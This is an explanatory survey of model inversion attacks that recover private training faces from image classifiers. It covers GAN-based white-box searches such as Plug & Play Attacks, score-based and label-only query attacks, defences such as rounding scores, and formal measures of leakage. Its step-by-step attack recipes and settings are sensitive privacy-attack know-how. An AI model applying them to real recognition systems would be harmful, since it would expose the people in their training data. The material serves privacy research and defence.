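Here C(G(z)) is the target classifier's confidence that the generated face belongs to the target person. The identity term L_id is low when this confidence is high, and the realism term L_prior is low when the discriminator rates the image as realistic. The reconstruction is G(ẑ). As in the general form of an inversion, the objective balances fit against plausibility, but the prior now comes from public photographs.

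The attack used λᵢ = 100, so the identity term dominated for most of the search. Raising the confidence from 0.01 to 0.50 lowers the weighted identity term by about 390, whereas raising it from 0.98 to 0.99 lowers it by about 1. The realism score can make a difference late in the search, but most of the realism comes from the generator. The attack took 1,500 steps from each of five random starting points and kept the result with the lowest identity loss.

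Attack accuracy rose from 0% to 28%, 44% and 46% on the three networks. For the best-performing face recogniser, top-5 accuracy was 76%. As a control, the researchers generated faces without the target model. These looked real but matched the targets 0% of the time, so the attack's success depended on information from the model.

The same control is useful when the attacker starts with part of a photograph. When the middle of the face was covered, the attack on the best recogniser reached 82%, but filling in the gap from public data alone reached 34%. With a mask that hid all the identifying features, the figures were 64% and 20%. Reporting only the 82% would attribute some successes to the model that the visible parts of the photograph explain.

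The attacker doesn't need many public photographs, but they should resemble the private ones. Cutting the public set from 1,000 people to 100 lowered attack accuracy by 6 or 7 percentage points. Accuracy fell by more than 20 points when the public faces came from another dataset, where more people wore sunglasses. The researchers recovered much of this loss by rotating and cropping the new photographs to match.

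### Predictive power and vulnerability

Zhang and colleagues also proved a theorem. They say it shows that highly predictive models are unavoidably vulnerable to inversion, but the result is narrower than that.

Split each record into a sensitive part s, such as the features of a face, and a non-sensitive part n, such as the background. For a label y, the predictive power of the sensitive part under model f is

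U_f(n, y) = E[log p_f(y | s, n) − log p_f(y | n)],

where the average is over the values of s that actually occur with y and n. It measures how much more probability the model gives the label when it can use the sensitive part.

By Bayes' rule, an attacker with the right prior can calculate

p_f(s | y, n) = p_f(y | s, n) · p(s | n) / p_f(y | n).

The theorem compares this with the true distribution p(s | y, n), using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. It is 0 when the two are the same. Substituting the attacker's distribution into the definition gives

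KL(true ‖ attacker's) = K − U_f(n, y),

where K does not depend on the model. Every gain in predictive power therefore brings the attacker equally closer to the truth. If one model has at least as much predictive power as another for every label, the attacker's distribution from the first is at least as accurate as from the second.

Predictive power differs from classification accuracy. Suppose a sensitive feature has two equally common values, A and B, but 90% of the people with label y have A. The table compares three invented models.

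| Model | Confidence in y for A | Confidence in y for B | Attacker's probability of A | Predictive power | KL divergence from the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well calibrated | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.368 | 0 |
| Underconfident | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.142 | 0.226 |
| Overconfident | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.224 | 0.144 |

All three models return y for A and the other label for B, so they are equally accurate as classifiers. But they give the attacker different probabilities, and only the well-calibrated model's are correct.

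The theorem also assumes that the attacker knows the true prior p(s | n) and can compute the whole distribution. Real attackers estimate the prior from public data and search for a few good images. Experiments therefore measure what a particular search finds, rather than the theorem's limit on what an ideal attacker can learn from a model. This helps explain why the 2015 results showed the opposite trend. The softmax model made the most classification errors of the three small networks, but it gave the clearest faces because it was the easiest to search.

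The theorem concerns the distribution of features among everyone with a given label, not the memorisation of particular photographs. Zhang and colleagues contrast it with an earlier analysis by Yeom and others, in which a model becomes more vulnerable as it overfits its training data. That analysis assumes the attacker already knows the joint distribution of features and labels, and so could work out p(s | y, n) without the model. The attacker would need the model only to learn about the specific training set.

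Zhang and colleagues varied predictive power by using more training photographs per person and adding standard training techniques, dropout and batch normalisation. Models with more predictive power were generally easier to invert. This pattern held across several architectures, but later work found exceptions.

### Using the target model to train the generator

Chen and colleagues suspected that the 2019 attack had left much of the available information unused, and changed it in two ways.

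First, they used the target model while training the GAN, running every public photograph through it and recording the confidence vector. A stranger's photograph might score 0.6 for one private person and 0.2 for another, which suggests the stranger shares some features with each of them. The discriminator then had to predict these scores as well as tell real images from generated ones. This pushed the generator to preserve the features that the target model uses to tell people apart. Another loss term favoured generated faces that the target model classified with high confidence, as it tends to do with its own training data.

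Second, they searched for a distribution of faces instead of a single face, since many images fit one name. The attack represents the latent vector as

z = μ + σε, with ε drawn from a standard normal distribution,

and adjusts μ and σ so that faces drawn from this distribution are realistic and score highly for the target on average. Afterwards the attacker can generate as many different images of the person as they like.

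On photographs of 1,000 celebrities, the attack's accuracy was 72% to 81% across three networks, compared with 21% to 32% when Chen and colleagues ran the earlier attack. On the hardest network, recovering a distribution alone raised accuracy from 21% to 47%, and using the target model's labels alone raised it to 35%. All the changes together raised it to 72%. An attacker with three different networks trained on the same private photographs could combine them and reach 95%, so releasing several versions of a model can expose more than releasing one.

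*Variational Model Inversion Attacks* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2022) also treats inversion as recovering a distribution. It derives an objective that rewards both accuracy and variety, and applies it to faces and chest X-rays.

Tailoring the attack to one model adds work. Chen and colleagues' method needs a new GAN for every target model, and Wang and colleagues' method fits a separate distribution for every person. Both methods also worked best when the public and private photographs were similar. When Chen and colleagues trained their GAN on other face collections, accuracy on the hardest network fell from 72% to 36% with one and to 13% with another.

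### Reusing a general face generator

Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2022), in *Plug & Play Attacks*, showed that an attacker does not need to train a generator. They downloaded StyleGAN2, a public generator already trained on 70,000 photographs from Flickr, and used it to attack many classifiers. Their attack, usually abbreviated to PPA, has three stages.

1. **Initial selection.** Generate 2,000 random faces, score them with the target model and keep the latent vectors of the 200 that score highest for the target person.
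2. **Optimisation.** Improve each latent vector by gradient descent. At every step, crop the generated face at random before passing it to the target model, so that the result cannot depend on one exact arrangement of pixels.
3. **Final selection.** Apply 100 random transformations to each finished face and keep the 50 faces whose average score stays highest.

The last stage separates good likenesses from bad ones. After optimisation, nearly all the images score close to 1, including bad ones, and an attacker has no evaluator to sort them. Struppek and colleagues found that cropping or resizing misleading images tends to make their scores fall sharply, while scores for good likenesses stay high. Leaving out this stage lowered attack accuracy from 94% to 80% in one experiment.

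They also replaced the usual loss function. With cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the target's confidence, the pull on the target's raw score has strength 1 − p, where p is the current confidence. At p = 0.5 the strength is 0.5, but at p = 0.99 it is only 0.01. The search therefore slows down once the classifier is confident, even if the face still looks wrong. Struppek and colleagues used the Poincaré distance instead, a measure from hyperbolic geometry:

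d(u, v) = arcosh(1 + 2‖u − v‖² / ((1 − ‖u‖²)(1 − ‖v‖²))).

Here u is the list of the model's raw scores, scaled so that their absolute values add up to 1, and v has 0.9999 for the target and 0 for everyone else. Near the target the denominator is close to zero, so small differences still produce large changes in the distance and the search keeps moving. Replacing this distance with cross-entropy lowered accuracy from 94% to 76%.

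Struppek and colleagues compared four attacks on a network trained on FaceScrub, a set of photographs of 530 celebrities, using the Flickr photographs as public data for all four. PPA reached 88%, Wang and colleagues' attack 62%, the original GAN attack 13% and Chen and colleagues' attack 6%. The two lowest-scoring attacks used simpler generators, which may account for part of the gap. Struppek and colleagues also suspect that training a GAN around one target model makes it better at fooling that model when the public and private photographs differ in style.

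PPA even worked to some extent with a generator trained on faces in works of art, reaching 73% to 80% accuracy on FaceScrub and 31% to 40% on CelebA, a larger celebrity dataset. It was also much faster, producing 200 candidate images of a person in about five minutes on one graphics card, while Wang and colleagues' method took between 35 minutes and two hours just to fit the distribution for one person.

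PPA needs less than its predecessors because one public generator works for many targets and the public photographs can differ in style from the private ones. It still needs the target model's weights and a generator for the right kind of image. Good face generators are easy to download, but an attacker interested in an unusual type of medical scan might have to collect data and train a generator.

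### The strongest attacks in 2025 and 2026

PPA remains the standard attack on high-resolution face classifiers, and most stronger attacks build on it. Torp and colleagues (July 2026) used it alongside two newer attacks, IF-GMI and PPDG. IF-GMI extends the search to the generator's intermediate layers. *Confidently Wrong* (Zhang, Lan and colleagues, 2026) describes PPDG as running the PPA pipeline and also fine-tuning the generator on "pseudo-private" images, which are produced during the attack.

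Much of the recent progress has come from small changes to the search. Peng, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*, computed the gradient on 50 slightly altered copies of each generated face and followed the average. The best version cropped, flipped and rotated the copies.

Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, made the steps ten times larger and tried two replacements for the Poincaré loss. One was ordinary cross-entropy, which Struppek and colleagues had abandoned. The other was a variant called negative label smoothing, which sets the target class's label slightly above 1, so the gradient doesn't vanish even when the model is fully confident.

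The table gives results for classifiers without any defence, all with white-box access.

| Study | Classifier | Private faces | Standard PPA | Modified attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | ResNet-18 | FaceScrub | 81.5% | 93.8% |
| Peng and colleagues | ResNet-18 | CelebA | 86.1% | 91.3% |
| Smith and colleagues | ResNet-152 | FaceScrub | 82.3% | 96.9% |
| Smith and colleagues | ResNet-152 | CelebA | 45.9% | 69.5% |

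Comparisons within a row are more reliable than comparisons between rows. In four papers, standard PPA scored 92.7%, 88.2%, 85.9% and 82.3% against undefended ResNet-152 networks trained on FaceScrub. The networks and evaluators differed between papers, even though the architecture and dataset had the same names. Smith and colleagues' figures for the modified attack are the best of three versions, as judged by the evaluator, and a real attacker would have to choose a version without the evaluator.

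Even so, on FaceScrub an attacker with the model's weights and a public generator can produce a likeness that the evaluator recognises for nearly every person in the training set. Because simple retuning has improved attacks, older, lower success rates may reflect the weakness of the attack more than the resistance of the model. Smith and colleagues found the same problem in tests of defences that change how a model trains.

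### Why some models are easier to invert

Peng and colleagues offer a geometric explanation of why generators help so much and why some models leak more than others. It starts from the manifold hypothesis, that natural images lie on or near a surface, called a manifold, with far fewer dimensions than an image has pixels. Moving along the surface turns one plausible face into another, for example by widening the jaw, while moving off it adds patterns that no photograph would have.

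When they examined the gradients that attackers follow, the gradients looked mostly like noise. A generator filters out much of this noise. If J is the matrix that describes how each latent number changes each pixel, then the chain rule gives

∇_z L = Jᵀ ∇_x L,

and a small step of size η changes the image by approximately −η J Jᵀ ∇_x L. This change always lies along the generator's surface. Any part of the pixel gradient that points off the surface has no effect.

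In the two-pixel example from earlier, suppose that real faces always have two equally bright pixels, so the generator produces only images of the form (z, z). The confidence gradient at mid-grey was (0.79, −0.39). The gradient for z is the sum of these two values, about 0.39, so a step brightens both pixels to 0.54. The confidence rises only to 0.75, but the image is still a face. The pixel search reached 0.80 by making one pixel brighter than the other, so its image was not a face.

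Peng and colleagues measure how much of a gradient survives the filter with an alignment score:

AS = ‖P ∇_x L‖ / ‖∇_x L‖,

where P projects the gradient onto the directions that stay on the surface. A score of 1 means that the whole gradient is useful, and in the two-pixel example the score is 0.32. Even a random direction has a score of about √(k/d) for a surface with k dimensions among d pixel values. With k = 100 and d = 12,288, for example, that is 0.09. Two ordinary face classifiers had scores of only about 0.15 and 0.18 on a related measure that uses the gradients of the model's outputs on training images. In other words, only 2% to 3% of the gradient's squared length lay along the surface.

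One hypothesis is that models are easier to invert when their gradients align better with the surface. Researchers tested this by fine-tuning a face classifier with an extra reward for alignment, then attacking several versions of it.

| Model | Alignment score | Test accuracy | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.175 | 96.5% | 77.9% |
| Model A | 0.253 | 94.9% | 79.7% |
| Model B | 0.339 | 93.8% | 80.8% |
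| Model C | 0.406 | 91.8% | 69.7% |

Models A and B were less accurate than the ordinary model but slightly easier to invert, so accuracy can't be the whole explanation. Alignment also stayed roughly constant across ordinary models of different accuracy, which suggests that it is a separate factor. But the increases in attack accuracy were under 3 points, and model C had the best alignment and was the hardest to invert. Peng and colleagues attribute this to model C's lower accuracy, which is plausible, but the hypothesis is harder to test when alignment and accuracy change together.

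The averaging attack is better evidence that noisy gradients matter. If the useful directions are consistent across slightly altered copies of a face and the noise isn't, averaging over the copies should help. It did for all six combinations of network and dataset tested at high resolution, though the attack took 1.5 to 3.1 times as long. But this doesn't show that noise explains the differences between models, since less noise would help most searches.

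Torp and colleagues have a related explanation based on robust features, patterns that remain useful for classification when someone makes tiny adversarial changes to an image. These patterns tend to be visible to people, like the shape of a nose. Other patterns predict identity just as well but are too faint for people to see, and a reconstruction based on them won't look like anyone. When they trained one network to rely on the faint patterns, PPA's accuracy fell from 84% to 6.5%.

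The two accounts may describe the same property. Smith and colleagues suggest that gradients that follow meaningful features could make a model both more robust and easier to invert. They tested a formula that predicts attack accuracy from a model's ordinary accuracy and its robustness. On a broader set of models than it was derived from, the formula explained only about 32% of the variation in the results of standard attacks. It explained 74% when they retuned the attacks and used an evaluator trained to rely on robust features.

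The search also depends on how the model's confidence varies across the generator's latent space. *Confidently Wrong* mapped part of that space, measuring confidence that each face was the target's. For an ordinary model, confidence was high only in a small region around the target's face, so a rising score led the search towards the right person. Some defended models were highly confident over much larger regions, and the search stopped at the wrong face.

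The same researchers then made an ordinary model more confident by multiplying its raw scores by a constant. This did not change any of its answers, but PPA's accuracy fell from 90% to 56%. An attacker with the weights could reverse the multiplication, so the drop reflects a weakness in the attack, not a loss of information from the model.

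## Attacks on classifiers with queries alone

Gradient attacks need the model's weights, which many face recognition services keep on their own servers. A customer submits a photograph and gets back a name, usually with a confidence score. Fredrikson and colleagues showed in 2015 that an attacker with only this access can estimate the gradient from the scores, though the attack would have taken months on all but the simplest network. Later attacks need far fewer queries, and some need only the name.

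### Estimating the gradient from scores

To find out how a pixel affects the score, the attacker brightens it slightly and queries the model, then darkens it slightly and queries again. For pixel i and a small change h,

∂f_t/∂xᵢ ≈ (f_t(x + h·eᵢ) − f_t(x − h·eᵢ)) / 2h,

where eᵢ is 1 at pixel i and 0 everywhere else. The two-pixel classifier from the last section had a confidence of 0.73 at mid-grey. Moving its first pixel to 0.51 gives 0.7389, and moving it to 0.49 gives 0.7231. The difference divided by 0.02 is 0.79, the same slope that a white-box attacker would compute.

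The estimate is accurate but slow. Each step needs two queries for each of 10,304 pixels, or 20,608 queries, which take 24 minutes at about 70 milliseconds each. The white-box attacks on the two larger networks took about 3,100 and 4,700 steps on average. At that rate, a single face would take 64 or 97 million queries and about 52 or 79 days, in line with the 50 to 80 days that Fredrikson and colleagues estimated. The higher figures are rough because the white-box attack on the autoencoder searched over a hidden layer that a black-box attacker cannot reach.

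The softmax model was much easier to attack. The attack took about a minute, and the images looked identical to those made with exact gradients. Its 5.6 steps required about 115,000 queries, so each query must have taken about half a millisecond rather than 70 milliseconds.

A service can disrupt these estimates by rounding its scores. If it rounds the two confidences above to the nearest 0.1, both become 0.7 and the estimated slope is 0. If it rounds them to the nearest 0.05, they become 0.75 and 0.70, and the estimated slope is about three times too steep. Fredrikson and colleagues tried several rounding levels on the softmax model. At 0.05 the attack no longer produced a recognisable face, and at 0.1 it produced no image at all, probably because the search could not start. A black starting image gets a confidence of roughly 1/40, or 0.025, which rounds to 0. Changing one pixel slightly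 cannot raise it to the 0.05 needed to round up, so every estimated slope is 0.

The researchers did not test an attacker who adapts to rounding, for example by changing many pixels at once so that the score moves by more than the rounding step. Rounding also does nothing against attacks that don't use the scores.

### Training a network to reverse the classifier

Yang, Chang and Liang (2019), in *Adversarial Neural Network Inversion via Auxiliary Knowledge Alignment*, replaced the search with a second network. The attacker collects public images, sends each one to the classifier F and records its confidence vector. They then train an inversion network G to turn the vectors back into images, by minimising the average of

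‖G(F(a)) − a‖²

over the public images a. Researchers had trained similar decoders before, but on the classifier's own training data, which an attacker would not have.

The trained network, G, can perform both kinds of inversion. For input inversion, the attacker obtains the confidence vector of someone else's photograph, perhaps because that person posted the scores online, and G estimates the photograph. For training-data inversion, the attacker creates a vector with 1 for the target person and 0 for everyone else, and G returns a likeness of the target.

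Services with many classes may release only the highest scores. Yang and colleagues therefore truncate the vectors, keeping the m largest scores and setting the rest to zero:

trunc₂(0.5, 0.04, 0.3, 0.1, 0.06) = (0.5, 0, 0.3, 0, 0).

A network trained on full vectors produced meaningless images from heavily truncated ones. Training on vectors truncated in the same way fixed this.

The main target was a classifier for 530 people in FaceScrub. The auxiliary data was about 196,000 CelebA photographs of 9,881 other celebrities, so using each photograph once would take as many queries. Yang and colleagues compared the reconstructions with the originals by eye. Many reconstructions were recognisable, even though G had never seen the people. The low scores held some of the detail, since G rebuilt one face in profile as a frontal view from the top 10 or 50 scores and recovered the profile only with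 the top 100. Auxiliary pictures of animals and vehicles gave poor results.

The method did badly when Kahla and colleagues later measured its class likenesses with an evaluator, reaching an attack accuracy of 2% or less in their main tests on three face datasets. This is probably because many different images fit a vector that indicates only one person, and minimising squared error favours a blurry average of them. These tests are weak evidence about input inversion, where the attacker has more of the scores and wants one particular photograph.

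Yang and colleagues also considered a dishonest developer who trains the classifier and the inversion network together. The developer adds the inversion network's reconstruction error to the classifier's loss, which makes the scores carry more detail about each input. The developer can then reconstruct photographs from scores that users share.

### Searching a generator with scores

An attacker can also search the latent space of a face generator, as white-box attackers do, but use the classifier's scores to guide the search. MIRROR, a 2022 attack by An and colleagues, can do this with a genetic algorithm. It scores a population of latent vectors, keeps the best and recombines them to make the next generation.

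Han, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Black-Box Model Inversion Attacks*, trained an agent to propose latent vectors and rewarded it according to the target model's scores. The agent receives a random latent vector s and proposes another, a. The search then moves to

s′ = αs + (1 − α)a.

A larger α gives more varied images, but the main experiments used α = 0, so the agent's proposal was simply the next vector. With the weights that Han and colleagues chose, the reward then simplifies to

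R = 4 log p + 8 log max(10⁻⁷, p − q),

where p is the confidence for the target person and q is the highest confidence for anyone else. If the generated face scores 0.5 for the target and 0.3 for the runner-up, the reward is −15.6. If the runner-up scores only 0.05, it rises to −9.2. As long as someone else scores higher than the target, the second term alone is about −129. The agent therefore learns to produce faces that the classifier does not confuse with other people's.

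Han and colleagues' attack needs a new agent and 40,000 trial images for each target person. They trained the generator on 30,000 photographs of celebrities outside the private set and attacked three classifiers of 1,000 celebrities each. Attack accuracy was 66%, 80% and 79%, compared with 41%, 57% and 53% for MIRROR. Accuracy on the third classifier fell to 43% when the generator's training photographs came from Flickr instead.

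More queries did not always help. On a classifier of 50 people, the attack's accuracy peaked after about 25,000 trials and then declined as the agent overfitted to the target model. Without an evaluator, a real attacker would not know when to stop. *PPO-MI* (2025) uses a different reinforcement-learning algorithm to reduce the number of queries.

### Moving away from the decision boundary

Without scores, every image the classifier labels as the target person looks equally good to the attacker. The label changes only at the decision boundary, where the classifier switches to another person. Kahla and colleagues reasoned that the best likenesses lie far from this boundary, so they built a search that uses only labels to move away from it.

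1. Generate random faces until the classifier labels one as the target person. Call its latent vector z.
2. Pick 32 random points on a sphere of radius R = 2 around z, generate their faces and query the label of each.
3. If some of the faces get another label, move z away from the average direction of those points. Undo the move if the new face loses the target label.
4. If all 32 have the target label, multiply R by 1.3.
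5. Repeat from step 2, and stop after 1,000 rounds without a larger sphere that fits.

The direction of each move is

M̂ = (1/N) Σ Φ(z + R·uₙ)·uₙ,

where the uₙ are the N random directions and Φ is 0 for a face with the target label and −1 for any other. Suppose the latent space has two dimensions and the attacker tests four points, to the north, south, east and west of z. If only the eastern face gets another label, M̂ = (−0.25, 0), and z moves west.

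For a linear classifier, Kahla and colleagues proved that this direction approaches the true gradient as the sphere grows. With a curved boundary, a sphere that is too large makes the estimate worse. Their experiment on a classifier of CelebA faces fits both results. The attack reached a radius of 7.43 for all 300 targeted people, and its accuracy rose from 23% at the starting radius to 72% at that radius. Accuracy peaked at 80% among the 71% of people for whom the attack reached a radius of 12.55, then fell at larger radii.

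The attack's final accuracy was 76% on CelebA, 66% on PubFig83 and 36% on FaceScrub when the generator was trained on other people from the same dataset. PubFig83 had only 33 people available for this training, and accuracy there rose to 80% when the generator was trained on the larger and more varied Flickr collection instead. On CelebA, which has thousands of public identities, the same change lowered accuracy to 46%.

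Kahla and colleagues put the number of queries at 10,000 to 16,000 per person. This seems to leave out the 32,000 queries added by the stopping rule, which requires 1,000 unsuccessful rounds of 32 queries. The attacker must also find a starting image. Han and colleagues point out that there is no guarantee of how long this takes, and that for some people the generator may never produce one.

The attack depends on label changes near the decision boundary. In *Robust Privacy*, a defence that keeps the label constant around each input cut the attack's success rate from 73% to 4%.

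### Building a surrogate from labels

Nguyen, Chandrasegaran and colleagues used the labels to train a surrogate model (*Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Knowledge Transfer*, 2023). The attacker has the surrogate's weights, so they can run a white-box attack on it.

The simplest way to train a surrogate is to have the target model label public photographs. But some people in the private training data resemble few of the strangers in those photographs, so the surrogate gets hardly any examples of them. Nguyen and colleagues instead trained a GAN that produces a face for a requested person. The target model labels each generated face, and a classifier inside the GAN learns to predict that label. The generator learns to make faces that this classifier assigns to the requested person. The GAN uses public photographs only to learn what real faces look like.

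To compare the surrogates, they ran the white-box attack by Chen and colleagues on each. Attack accuracy was 6% with labelled public photographs, 10% after rebalancing them and 42% with the GAN. In the strongest version, they trained three more surrogates on generated faces and used a newer white-box method to attack them together.

| Private faces | Public faces | Boundary attack | Surrogate attack |
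|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | CelebA | 73.9% | 93.9% |
| CelebA | Flickr | 43.0% | 62.1% |
| PubFig83 | PubFig83 | 55.6% | 80.0% |
| FaceScrub | FaceScrub | 40.2% | 58.6% |

These results are for one network design and 64 × 64 pixel images. On another network with 128 × 128 images from CelebA, the surrogate attack reached 71% and the boundary attack 50%.

Hiding a target model's confidence scores doesn't stop an attacker from approximating them, because a surrogate trained only on the target's labels can learn similar scores. Nguyen and colleagues explain that networks fit clear, common patterns first, so the surrogate soon gives high confidence to faces with a person's typical features, and the target tends to do the same. When they checked generated faces to which the surrogate gave confidence above 0.9, few had low confidence under the target.

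Training the surrogates took 12.66 million queries, while the boundary attack used 17.98 million in total on the same classifier. Once trained, the surrogates can be used to attack anyone the classifier can identify without further queries, so the saving depends on the number of targets. Nguyen and colleagues followed the set-up of Kahla and colleagues, who attacked 300 people. If they also attacked 300, the boundary attack used about 60,000 queries per person, and the surrogates require fewer queries only for an attacker with more than about 210 targets. Services can limit or ban heavy users, so an attacker who wants a single face would probably prefer the boundary attack.

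Two other label-only methods avoid a separate search for each person. *Label-only Model Inversion Attack* (Ye, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) uses distances to the decision boundary to estimate the missing confidence vectors, then trains an inversion network on them. *Unstoppable Attack* (2023) uses public images labelled by the target model to train a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise. The attacker can then request an image for any label. Liu and Zhu had little success with a diffusion attack of this kind on palmprints.

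### Whether queries can beat gradients

Some of these attacks have outperformed white-box ones. Han and colleagues compared six attacks on their three CelebA classifiers.

| Attack | What the attacker sees | VGG16 | ResNet-152 | Face.evoLVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Weights | 18.5% | 30.0% | 25.4% |
| Chen and colleagues | Weights | 70.3% | 76.5% | 74.1% |
| Yang and colleagues | Scores | 7.5% | 4.1% | 11.1% |
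| MIRROR | Scores | 41.3% | 57.0% | 53.0% |
| Han and colleagues | Scores | 65.9% | 80.4% | 79.3% |
| Kahla and colleagues | Labels | 58.1% | 72.9% | 72.1% |

The score-based attack by Han and colleagues beat both white-box attacks on two of the three classifiers, and the label-only attack beat MIRROR on all three. These results are better evidence about the search methods than about the value of weights or scores. MIRROR and the attacks by Zhang, Han and Kahla and their colleagues all used the same generator, and the one with access to gradients did worst. Kahla and colleagues suggest that it optimises a single point and can get stuck on a narrow peak of high confidence that does not represent the person. Their own attack looks for a region with the right label, and the attack by Chen and colleagues searches for a distribution of faces.

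The white-box attacks in these comparisons date from 2019 and 2021 and worked on small images. Torp and colleagues raised this objection in July 2026 and said that newer high-resolution white-box attacks are "likely" to outperform the query-based ones, but they did not test this. The surrogate attack's 71% on CelebA falls within the 46% to 91% range of the recent white-box attacks described in the last section, but these figures are not directly comparable because the studies used different classifiers, image sizes and evaluators. Torp and colleagues are probably right, because methods have improved a great deal since 2021. An attacker with the weights can also run every query attack, so the wins for black-box attacks show only that the older white-box attacks left much of the available information unused.

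Liu and Zhu (2026) compared attacks that use scores with attacks that use only labels, running those of Han and colleagues and of Kahla and colleagues on classifiers of faces, palmprints and irises. They counted an attack as successful only if both the target model and an independent evaluator recognised the intended person.

| Data | People | Scores, up to 10,000 trials each | Labels, up to 100,000 queries each |
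|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 530 | 57.9% | 52.1% |
| Palmprints | 50 | 54.0% | 20.0% |
| Irises | 150 | 90.7% | 66.0% |

The label-only attacker did worse on all three despite being allowed many more queries, not counting those for finding a starting image. Withholding scores made little difference for faces but a large difference for palmprints, so a service should not assume that results on faces apply to its own data.

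Query attacks can also work on quantised models, where direct gradients fail. Liu and Zhu reduced the iris classifier to 4-bit precision and tuned the rounding to preserve accuracy. The score-based attack still succeeded for 87% of people and the label-only attack for 63%.

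## What counts as a successful inversion

To show that a model leaks, an attack has to beat the best guess the attacker could make without the model. For example, always guessing the most common VKORC1 genotype is right 36% of the time without a dosing model. Researchers disagree about what the best guess should take into account and, for images, about how to tell whether a reconstruction is correct.

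### A game with and without the model

*A Methodology for Formalizing Model-Inversion Attacks* (Wu, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2016) frames the comparison as a game, a common approach in cryptography. An attacker who has the model and a rival who doesn't both try to guess the same secret about a person.

1. Pick a random record z from the training set.
2. Give the attacker some background information about z and let them query the model. They guess the secret τ(z), for example a genotype.
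3. Give the rival background information but no model, and let them guess τ(z) too.

The leak is the difference in success:

advantage = |Pr[attacker is right] − Pr[rival is right]|.

A model leaks at most ε if every attacker has some rival whose success rate is within ε of theirs. (This ε is separate from the one in differential privacy.) An attack is therefore compared with the best available guess. The game averages over the whole training set because a useful model always reveals something about its inputs, so an attack will nearly always work on somebody.

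The warfarin attack fits the game as follows.

| | Attacker | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | VKORC1 genotype | VKORC1 genotype |
| Background | The patient's other attributes, stable dose and the marginals | The patient's other attributes and the marginals |
| Dosing model | Can query it | No access |

With success rates of 58% and 36%, the advantage is 0.22. But the 36% comes from a rival who uses only the genotype frequencies. VKORC1 variants are much more common in some populations than in others, so a rival who knew this could use the patient's race to guess better. The rival also lacks the dose, which would not help someone who had only the marginals, because they don't connect doses to genotypes. But Fredrikson and colleagues counted more than 50 papers by early 2013 that sought formulas for predicting the dose from these genes, and someone who had read one could work backwards from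 the dose without this particular model. The advantage would probably be smaller against a better-informed rival.

The game doesn't set a threshold for what counts as an attack. Wu and colleagues give the example of an advantage of 1/N on a training set of N people, and say that whether this counts depends on the context. For the 2,644 warfarin patients, it would mean one extra correct guess across all of them. They also point out that the game covers only one organisation. If another hospital collected similar data and published its own model, that model might reveal the same facts about the first hospital's patients.

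### How much a yes/no model can reveal

For simple models, the best possible advantage has an exact formula. Suppose a model takes n yes/no features and returns "yes" or "no", and the attacker knows the output and every feature except one. Because the features are independent and each is equally likely to be "yes" or "no", someone guessing the missing feature without the model is right half the time.

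The influence of feature i, written Infᵢ, is the probability that flipping this feature changes the model's output. The attacker runs the model with both values of the hidden feature. If the outputs differ, only one matches the known output, which gives the answer. If they are the same, the attacker has to guess. The success rate is therefore

Infᵢ · 1 + (1 − Infᵢ) · ½ = ½ + Infᵢ/2,

and the advantage is half the influence. Wu and colleagues proved that no attacker can do better. The training method and data matter only through the function they produce.

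It is generous to assume that the attacker knows the other features exactly, so they also considered an attacker who sees each one with correlation ρ, meaning that each observed value is right with probability (1 + ρ)/2, or 95% at ρ = 0.9. The table compares three functions under both assumptions, with the attacker using the same two-query method.

| The model returns "yes" if | Influence of each feature | Advantage, exact knowledge | Advantage, ρ = 0.9 |
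|---|---|---|---|
| An odd number of 20 features are "yes" (parity) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.07 |
| Most of 21 features are "yes" (majority) | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| All 20 features are "yes" | 0.000002 | 0.000001 | 0.0000004 |

With parity, flipping any feature always changes the output, so an attacker with exact knowledge is never wrong. With noisy knowledge, about one of the 19 known features will be wrong on average. One error reverses the attacker's conclusion, and a second error cancels the first. The attacker is right only when the number of errors is even, and the influence in the formula falls from 1 to

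0.9¹⁹ ≈ 0.135.

Half of this is an advantage of about 0.07. Wu and colleagues call the effect "invertibility interference" and suggest that a little noise may sometimes prevent inversion with little downside.

Parity is an extreme case, though. A majority vote loses only about half of its smaller advantage, because an error in one feature often leaves the result unchanged. A linear dosing model is more like the majority vote, because if the attacker has a patient's weight slightly wrong, the predicted dose changes only slightly.

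The two-query method isn't always the best when the attacker's knowledge is noisy. If the third model returns "yes", every feature must be "yes", whatever the attacker observed. An attacker who uses this fact keeps the full advantage of 0.000001. The noisy figures therefore apply only to the two-query method, although no method can do better for parity.

The same work shows that a model's layers can leak a lot even if each passes only one bit to the next. Suppose the attacker knows half of the input and wants to compute something that depends on both halves. If the unknown half has two bits, one layer could send a 1 only for 00, a later one only for 01, and so on for 10 and 11. An attacker who sees which layer sends the 1 knows the whole input.

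This construction works for any yes/no question about the input, but it needs 2ⁿ⁺¹ layers if the unknown half of the input has n bits, or about two million layers for 20 bits. The attacker must also be able to stop at the right layer. Much of the information comes from the position of the 1, so "one bit" understates what the attacker sees. The result proves that narrow channels between layers do not guarantee privacy, but it is not evidence that ordinary networks leak in this way.

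### Learning about a person or a population

The game counts everything the attacker learns from the model as a leak, including general facts about the world, and many privacy researchers object to this. *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and colleagues, 2021), a response to a study of US census data, gives the example of a 40-year-old smoker, Mr. S. Medical research shows that smoking causes cancer, so anyone who knows that he smokes can infer that his risk is higher. The paper argues that the research did not violate his privacy, since it would have reached the same conclusion without him, and that saying otherwise would mean treating science as a privacy attack.

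Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy, had addressed the issue in a 2016 post, "Statistical inference considered harmful". OpenDP's *cs208 annotated bibliography* lists the post as a response to inference attacks on machine learning. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) also criticises comparisons between what people know before and after a data release. Differential privacy instead compares releases with and without one person's record.

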